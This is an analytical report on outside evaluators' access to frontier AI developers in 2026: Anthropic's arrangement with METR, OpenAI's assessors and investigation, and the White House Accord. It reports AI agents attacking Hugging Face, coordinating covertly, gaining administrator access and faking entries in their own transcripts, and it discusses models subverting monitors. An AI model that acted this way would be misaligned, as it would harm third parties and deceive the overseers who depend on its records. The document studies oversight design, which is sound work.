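Anthropic first committed to employee-level access in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Amodei wrote that developers must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up, and he proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He called the first step the key to verifying any promise about pace, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

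According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the essay said evaluators would get desks, badges, company computers and direct access to employees. They would publish their conclusions without editorial control by Anthropic, which could remove sensitive information but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Sam Altman backed the idea on X and promised that OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. OpenAI's pledge is separate from Anthropic's, so OpenAI has to settle its own terms with evaluators.

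Infobae objected that Anthropic had committed itself only to being monitored, since every step that would slow it down depended on others. That is true, and it means the evaluators had no shared limit to verify. But there is a case for bringing in evaluators first, because if a company promised to slow down before anyone could check, its rivals would have to trust the promise without evidence.

### The negotiation over publication

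Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, which was more control than the essay had suggested. One of them said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October. The Reuters article appeared the following week, so it can't have caused that shift.

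Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from evaluators that were new to it. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Neither statement flatly contradicts the story, and Anthropic's confirms part of it.

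The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, they discussed having their own employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

An observer makes sense while an evaluator is reading source code. In an interview, an observer would discourage an employee from admitting that colleagues routinely skip a safety check. An agreement could allow observers when evaluators read code but forbid them in interviews.

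The effect of the other precaution, a temporary ban on working with other developers, depends on whether it covers individuals or the whole organisation. An evaluator can easily keep the same six people away from other developers for a while. If the ban covered the whole organisation, several developers could not share one evaluator in the way the four companies shared METR in its pilot. METR published tests of OpenAI's internal monitoring a week after the Anthropic announcement, so Anthropic does not seem to have obtained a ban that broad. Press accounts don't say whether a narrower ban applies to the six individuals.

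A trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, a training method that makes a model much more capable is valuable to a competitor and alarming to an evaluator. A person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Reuters saw one existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. That clause might affect a few paragraphs of a report by an evaluator with an ordinary API account. But nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so the same clause would give the developer something close to a right to approve the whole report.

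### What METR obtained

Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. These conversations may matter as much as the hardware and system access, because internal systems contain only what people have written down, and evaluators have to know what to look for in them.

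Evaluators usually get much less than employee-level access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often receive limited access to models, limited information and little time, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is going further because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, as some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the material and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

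Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to METR, but UA.News describes the same three categories as material that Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. If METR can read the material but not publish it, METR can still tell readers whether its conclusions depend on that material, which it couldn't do without having seen it.

Two of the exclusions could hide evidence of risk, though all of them have obvious reasons. Companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, which can make the resulting documents privileged. METR might then miss the fullest account of the events it is supposed to report. A model's architecture, the design of its network, affects how well people can supervise it. A new architecture that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would weaken the monitoring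 that METR found promising in its pilot, and METR might have to infer the change from the model's behaviour.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. In the pilot, companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and any of them could leave silently. Anthropic has announced the current arrangement, so dropping METR silently would be hard.

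METR can complain about a redaction, but it can't restore the missing text, and no third party rules on the dispute. Readers therefore can't tell who is right when Anthropic and METR disagree about a redacted paragraph. A joint agreement could appoint someone both sides trust to read the paragraph and decide.

On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR proposed its own conditions, which Reuters summarises as private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and transparency about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic largely met the transparency condition by naming what is off limits and letting METR dispute redactions. The press accounts mention no deadline for publication and don't say whether interviews are private. Encouraging employees to talk to METR helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they can do so without a manager present.

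Evaluators had also issued minimum conditions in a public letter in September, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR obtained control of its findings and broad access, except to the excluded material. None of the reported terms protects it from retaliation, such as Anthropic ending the arrangement after a harsh report. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without common standards, developers control the access evaluators depend on, which gives them leverage over what evaluators report. A fixed term that the developer couldn't shorten would reduce that leverage.

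### Three tiers of evaluators

METR's terms are the most generous of three sets that Anthropic is developing. The table follows the account by Reuters.

| Tier | Scope | Information | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Less than in the second tier | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | Not reported | More than in the first tier | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute in public | None named |
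| Third | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Employee-level access | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August *risk report*, the company's assessment of the dangers its models pose. SecureBio previously published a pilot review of the preceding report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

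In September Anthropic said that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator. The planned work includes adversarial testing, in which the tester attacks a model to find its faults. Press accounts don't place Faculty in any tier, but in October Anthropic described all its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. An evaluator can apparently be "embedded" without employee-level access or as much freedom to publish as METR.

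Under the tiers, an evaluator's terms depend on its record with the developer. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to comment on and approve a new evaluator's reports while the evaluator learns how Anthropic's models work and the two establish a working relationship. This is a reasonable precaution, since a new evaluator may misread a test or be careless with secrets.

METR had reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion of one section. Anthropic had relied there partly on a survey of how employees used a model, which METR thought had too small a sample and poorly framed questions, among other problems. Anthropic still gave METR its widest access five months later, which is some evidence that it doesn't reserve good terms for lenient evaluators.

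SecureBio is in a more awkward position because Anthropic must approve its review and will then decide whether SecureBio deserves better terms. Even a conscientious reviewer might choose milder words, and the public would see only the approved version. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by ending the probation automatically after a set number of reports, or by letting someone else judge SecureBio's work.

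In a joint agreement, members would also have to recognise one another's evaluators. Otherwise an organisation with full publication rights at Anthropic might count as a newcomer at Google and need approval there.

Anthropic also says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. METR easily meets the financial criteria. By mid-August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, but it still depends on the companies for access.

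### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison holds in that both benefit from being on site every day. They see drafts, arguments and near misses that never reach an annual report, and the company can't tidy up for them as it could before a scheduled visit.

Anthropic chose METR, and METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Bank examiners, by contrast, get their authority from the law. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and the regulator they work for can order the bank to change. But METR can publish its findings, while US bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential. Publication is METR's main source of influence, and in a joint agreement it would also be how other members learned of a breach.

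In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed embedded evaluators of this kind as one of five principles for legislation on frontier AI. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents the five as a minimum. A developer that has only made a voluntary promise can end the arrangement, and a law of this kind could take away that power.

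Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that the team is too small, telling Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks are examined by whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Evaluators with employee-level access also have as much to read as an employee, and he expects a team that is also designing its own tests to spend most of its time keeping up. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was far more enthusiastic in the same article and hoped the arrangement would become standard.

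Earlier work by METR partly supports Krell. In March, METR reported that one employee had spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. A very small team can evidently find real faults in the systems it examines, but this also suggests that there may be more in the systems it didn't have time to examine.

The six METR employees might well be able to check a narrow promise, such as that nobody at Anthropic used a model internally before its tests were complete, but they can't certify that everything at the company is safe. To check such a promise, they would need to choose for themselves which logs to open and whom to question. If Anthropic doesn't know which records they will ask for, it has to keep all of them in order. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests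 matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is itself in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

### First results

As of early December, no report by the embedded team is publicly known. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but these continue the series it began in 2025. On 5 November it also published a longer study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it.

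The study is still useful because it shows what deep access can produce and what a developer can remove under a broad redaction right. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and figures on computing power, and conducted about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

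METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. Employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them as much as 12 times faster, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

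METR also compared the public and private versions of the August risk report with other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. A joint agreement needs this kind of verification, which checks a developer's public account against evidence the public can't see. Anthropic could redact non-public evidence from the study, but the criticism still reached the public.

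METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could describe its access, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Some of the most important findings did. According to Infobae, METR conceded that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

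McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is serious, particularly while rivals have made no binding promise to slow down. But it could justify hiding almost anything about the pace of a company's research, and members of an agreement to limit that pace would need some of this information. They could have the evaluator show the full report to a few agreed recipients instead of publishing it. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

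The study also supports Krell's objection. METR had 11 weeks and met often with the two Anthropic researchers it considered best informed on measuring the acceleration. Even so, it changed its view of what might slow progress several times as it received more detailed information, and it remained unsure of its conclusion. The embedded team also has to cover incidents and safety practices.

It is uncertain whether the October terms would have left more of the study intact. They allow only narrowly defined redactions, and the causes of faster research don't obviously fall under customer data, legal privilege or model architecture. But Anthropic gave "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material that it can't share publicly in its October announcement. If the terms allow Anthropic to remove such information from the embedded team's reports, a second study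 of the same question could have many of the same gaps, although METR would be free to object to them publicly.

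## OpenAI's outside investigators and assessors

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In November it signed agreements with four organisations, which it calls assessors, to study how it trains and tests its models. No other developer is a party to any of these agreements.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation was a voluntary for-cause inspection. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, while Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and joined under a contract with METR. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

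The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the last significant attack. It listed seven questions about the models: which ones took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which is a fair question, though a "yes" would partly excuse the models.

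OpenAI also limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, explaining that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The scope excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI initially planned for the researchers' inquiry to take two days. METR thinks a full investigation should also establish how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry can supply basic facts sooner.

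### How two days became six

On the first visit, the researchers received about 80 transcripts of what agents did and thought, and later about 200 more. OpenAI selected both sets. It also gave them the full contents of the message board the agents had used to coordinate, but only late on the last day. The researchers wrote in their draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. Before they returned, they proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without the broader data, which was faster.

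On their second visit, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers traced only three of these to an agent. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then used a simple search, similar to one the researchers had proposed, to collect nearly 1,200 transcripts, and invited the researchers back for 15 and 16 August. When they repeated their test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them. They did not learn until this third visit that agents had successfully faked some entries in their own transcripts.

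The test worked because OpenAI had supplied two sets of records for the researchers to compare. With only the first 285 transcripts, they might have written a coherent account based on less than a third of the evidence. A developer can unintentionally mislead an evaluator in this way by searching its files for what it already thinks is important. An agreement on for-cause inspections should therefore entitle the evaluator to a second source, such as network traffic logs, to check what the developer hands over.

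Although OpenAI was not obliged to extend the visits, both invitations came after the researchers had noted in drafts that their data might be incomplete. OpenAI may have just wanted a better report, but the researchers' right to describe limitations probably gave them some leverage, because a public report could have emphasized the missing evidence.

Some problems with the evidence would have remained even with more time on site. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the records, but can't rule it out. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. This was a sensible precaution after an attack, but it prevented the researchers from testing how the model would behave in other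 circumstances. An inspection clause could require a developer to copy its records as soon as it discovers an incident, and to keep a secured copy of the model for the evaluator.

The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and the researchers concede that they would have struggled to tell if it had misled them. The researchers also ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts but didn't have time to read much of the output from some of the searches. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites the reliance on AI agents as a reason to doubt that the study was complete. Using a rival's model instead would mean sending OpenAI's secrets to that rival. A better solution might be a model that anyone can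 download, which evaluators could run on OpenAI's own premises.

### Redactions, edits and future invitations

OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work in general language, but it could redact any other non-public information. The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to mark the gap. If they couldn't agree, the researchers could warn readers on the first page that something important was missing. On that page, they stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

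The researchers sent OpenAI six versions of the report between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI responded four times with feedback or redactions. The researchers corrected mistakes and also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A company can benefit from such changes even without a right to approve the report, because fewer people will see a finding that moves from the first page to the sixtieth. If the agreement required evaluators to publish the company's comments alongside their own replies, as government auditors often do, readers could judge whether the edits had softened the report.

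In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that they were aware throughout that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. This affected their judgement when they drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit. Their investigation, like METR's spring pilot, depended on developers' goodwill. If a joint agreement obliged every member to admit inspectors after a serious incident, inspectors would have much less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

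OpenAI imposed tighter publication terms on another exercise that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and that the researchers worked on OpenAI devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, though they expected more transparency in future.

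In October OpenAI told Reuters that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The monitoring exercise was at least an exception to that practice. Developers would do better to put the redaction rule in their joint agreement, so that evaluators don't have to negotiate for it on each visit.

### The four agreements of November 2026

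OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement. The table combines the announcement with details from Mother Jones and from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| Assessor | Question | Access | Duration | Publication |
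|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect this? | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant code, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Four months | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | What misaligned behaviour did OpenAI's own tests and monitors miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? A second assessment will examine the monitors | For the first assessment, checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not reported | Terms not reported |
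| Transluce | Are OpenAI's safety tests after training sufficient? In 2027, how does OpenAI use the results to decide on a release? | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Not reported, but continues into 2027 | Terms not reported |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not reported | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

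METR appears to have the most freedom in choosing what to test. It will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Within that run and the agreed access, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. But OpenAI stated in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". METR had published that proposal in October and, according to Mother Jones, wrote in it that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The scope of METR's second assessment was still under discussion when OpenAI made its announcement.

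Goodfire's work is the least like verification. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also notes that, according to The Information, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but findings written for OpenAI's staff will do little to help a rival check whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

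Transluce's work planned for 2027 is more relevant to a joint agreement. A developer can run excellent tests and then release a model that failed them. Transluce could establish whether tests affect OpenAI's decisions by studying how the company uses the results. It would probably need to see internal records from before a release, including records of any disagreements among staff. OpenAI would also have to approve the researchers Transluce interviews.

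### What Apollo may examine

Apollo, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, has published the most detailed terms of the four. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, although Apollo hasn't said when they will start, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. They will study *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the training and controls that keep it, or later models, doing what the developer intends. They will assess four claims:

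1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts in the records is reassuring only if the records would have shown them. The fourth claim depends on whether training has distorted the model's written reasoning, a problem METR also faced in its pilot.

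The access OpenAI has promised fits these claims fairly well. UA.News reports that Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning records that include rewards and any available reasoning, and the ability to query checkpoints. With these records, Apollo can check whether OpenAI rewarded a model for the behaviour it later showed in a test. John Steidley of Palisade Research makes a similar point in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. He says an outsider needs such records to establish whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance.

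Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on. A finding that models did not attempt subversion during internal use would not cover a model outside the agreed set or an incident from the month before the agreed period. OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, and the same principle applies to redactions in Apollo's reports.

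This promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because evidence can be both damaging and commercially sensitive. Apollo can say that a redaction has weakened its conclusions or made them harder for readers to assess, but the terms reported so far don't include a way for an outsider to settle disputes.

OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps once an assessor knows whom to ask for, but an employee with bad news may not want the company to know who shared it.

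### The attestation rule

Apollo can publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that an agent doing routine work in October switched off part of the system monitoring it. The engineer's team switched that part back on and never filed a report. If the agent switched it off deliberately, the third claim is false.

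Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm the event in writing. If OpenAI does, Apollo can publish the attestation, and the public has the company's word as well as an anonymous engineer's. Apollo could also check the system's change history. If it shows that the agent made the change, Apollo can report the finding without an attestation. OpenAI could still ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, such as the commands the agent used, and readers would then have to rely on Apollo's description.

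Suppose OpenAI declines to attest and withholds the change history on security grounds. Apollo can't publish the engineer's account, but it can say that OpenAI declined an attestation relevant to the third claim and that Apollo's conclusion is weaker as a result.

The public learns more from a declined attestation if Apollo can be specific about it. "OpenAI declined to attest that no agent disabled its monitoring in October" would alarm most readers, while "OpenAI declined one attestation about internal use" might refer to anything from a serious incident to a dispute over wording. A contract could remove the doubt by letting the evaluator publish the exact question it asked.

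Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because the engineer might have misunderstood what happened or have a grudge against a colleague, and Apollo shouldn't publish gossip as fact. A formal statement also gives the company a reason to check its records carefully, since it will be embarrassed if somebody later proves the statement false. An ordinary duty to corroborate would also guard against gossip. Independent accounts of the same event from two engineers would usually be enough for a journalist, but probably not under Apollo's contract, because both accounts come from discussions with employees.

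The rule can also expose the source. OpenAI knows which employees Apollo may interview, so a request to confirm an unrecorded event in one team would point to a handful of people. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information, and it disputed the employees' account. Whoever is right, employees who have followed the dispute have a reason to say less to Apollo.

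Apollo could protect its sources somewhat by asking for attestations in batches. If it asked about the same twenty kinds of incident in every team, a question about disabled monitoring would not reveal that anyone had mentioned such an incident. A deadline would also help, because OpenAI could otherwise delay its reply for months instead of confirming or refusing. In a joint agreement, whoever settles disputes over redactions could also examine refused attestations.

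### Access by question and the September pledge

In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and many AI safety researchers said that the November terms fell well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. These are presumably Apollo and Transluce. She also said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Contact with only approved employees and no access to Slack does fall short of what an employee would need to do the job.

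Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. OpenAI also said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. These statements may be true, but they don't show that the assessors' access resembles an employee's. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and is glad that OpenAI is doing this at all, but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. According to TecnoAndroid, Apollo itself argues that a truly independent evaluation requires the access of an employee, though it calls the pilot an ambitious first step.

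OpenAI, however, said in its announcement that the agreements "support our commitments under the White House Accord", in which, ITPro reports, it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. This claim is modest and plausible because, according to Reuters, the one-page accord did not say how the assessments should work. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's pledge, which he takes as a sign that the company may be retreating from the pledge.

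Access tied to a question is consistent with OpenAI's earlier statements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, or to add evidence for them. In September 2026, the month of Altman's pledge, the company also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. The November agreements stay close to this usual position, which the pledge had gone beyond.

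Critics of access by question tend to understate the case for it. Jacob Krell's objection that METR's six people are too few to audit all of Anthropic applies less to a team with four claims to check. The developer also exposes fewer secrets, and readers can see what the evaluator set out to check. Access to a training run, the test results and the people responsible might be enough to verify a joint promise as narrow as stopping that run when a model fails a certain test.

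The weakness of scoped access is that somebody has to think of the right question in advance. At the start of 2026, an evaluator might not have thought to ask whether OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages in a store of software packages. An embedded evaluator with general access might overhear staff discussing it at lunch or read about it on Slack. A problem can also fall outside all four scopes. If a model misbehaves in one of OpenAI's smaller training runs, METR won't see it while examining the largest one, and Apollo will see it only if that model is on its list.

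Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, objects that the company can dictate different terms to each assessor. Some variation makes sense, because Goodfire needs to look inside models while Transluce needs to read test results. Differences in the rules on publication or on talking to staff are harder to justify, and they affect how far the public can trust any of the four assessors. A joint agreement could fix those rules for every evaluator and let technical access vary with the question. It could also let evaluators open a new question if they find signs of a different problem, and require the developer to grant the extra access or publicly explain its refusal.

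## The White House Accord and the planned industry standards body

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) All six companies signed the same text, so the Accord is closer to a joint agreement than the pledges Anthropic and OpenAI had made earlier that month. But it consists almost entirely of promises by each company about its own conduct, and it gives no signatory the right to check another.

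### Four layers of control

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep the models from hacking into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from both.

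If an agent tries to break into another firm's servers during a test, the company's monitoring software should raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the internal team should find out why and fix it. The outside auditor should assess the same software independently, and the board committee should make sure that managers act on the auditor's findings. This design is sensible because it covers training as well as release, and it lets the auditor reach the directors without going through managers who are in a hurry to launch a product.

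The phrase "operating as intended" is the weak point, because the company decides what it intends. If a company designs its monitor to catch only attacks on outside networks, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor works as intended while agents tamper with the company's own systems. The auditor needs a standard that the company didn't write, and the Accord doesn't contain one. The signatories promise only to meet and "establish standards and best practices", which is the one thing the Accord requires them to do together.

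The Accord's opening sentence makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Meta's position is similar. It thinks companies should answer for their own products and has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). This similarity may explain why Mark Zuckerberg could sign the Accord while opposing a common standards body.

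### What the Accord leaves open

The text doesn't specify what the outside auditor may see. It lets each company choose its own auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as a strength, since it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the companies have no common auditor or testing method. One signatory could give six researchers employee-level access for a year, another could pay a consultancy to read its policy documents for a week, and both could say they had kept the promise.

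The text also does not define "independent". Faculty, one of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to Accenture, which has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

NPR also reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The signatories could have written AEF-1 into the Accord or adopted it since, which would have given every auditor the same minimum conditions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate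 terms to evaluators, and he thinks only a legal mandate would change that.

Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the company's own board committee. The company doesn't have to publish the reports or show them to the government or the other signatories, so OpenAI could comply in full without Google finding out whether it had.

The text contains no penalties either. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that breaks a public promise. The threat is credible because the FTC is already investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But to prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a company's statement was misleading, which is hard to do for a claim that controls were "robust". It would be much easier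 if a company announced that it had hired an auditor when it hadn't.

Signatories have begun to fill some of these gaps separately. Anthropic has arrangements with Accenture's Faculty and with METR, and OpenAI has contracts with four assessors. Press accounts up to early December don't name an auditor that Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI has hired under the Accord.

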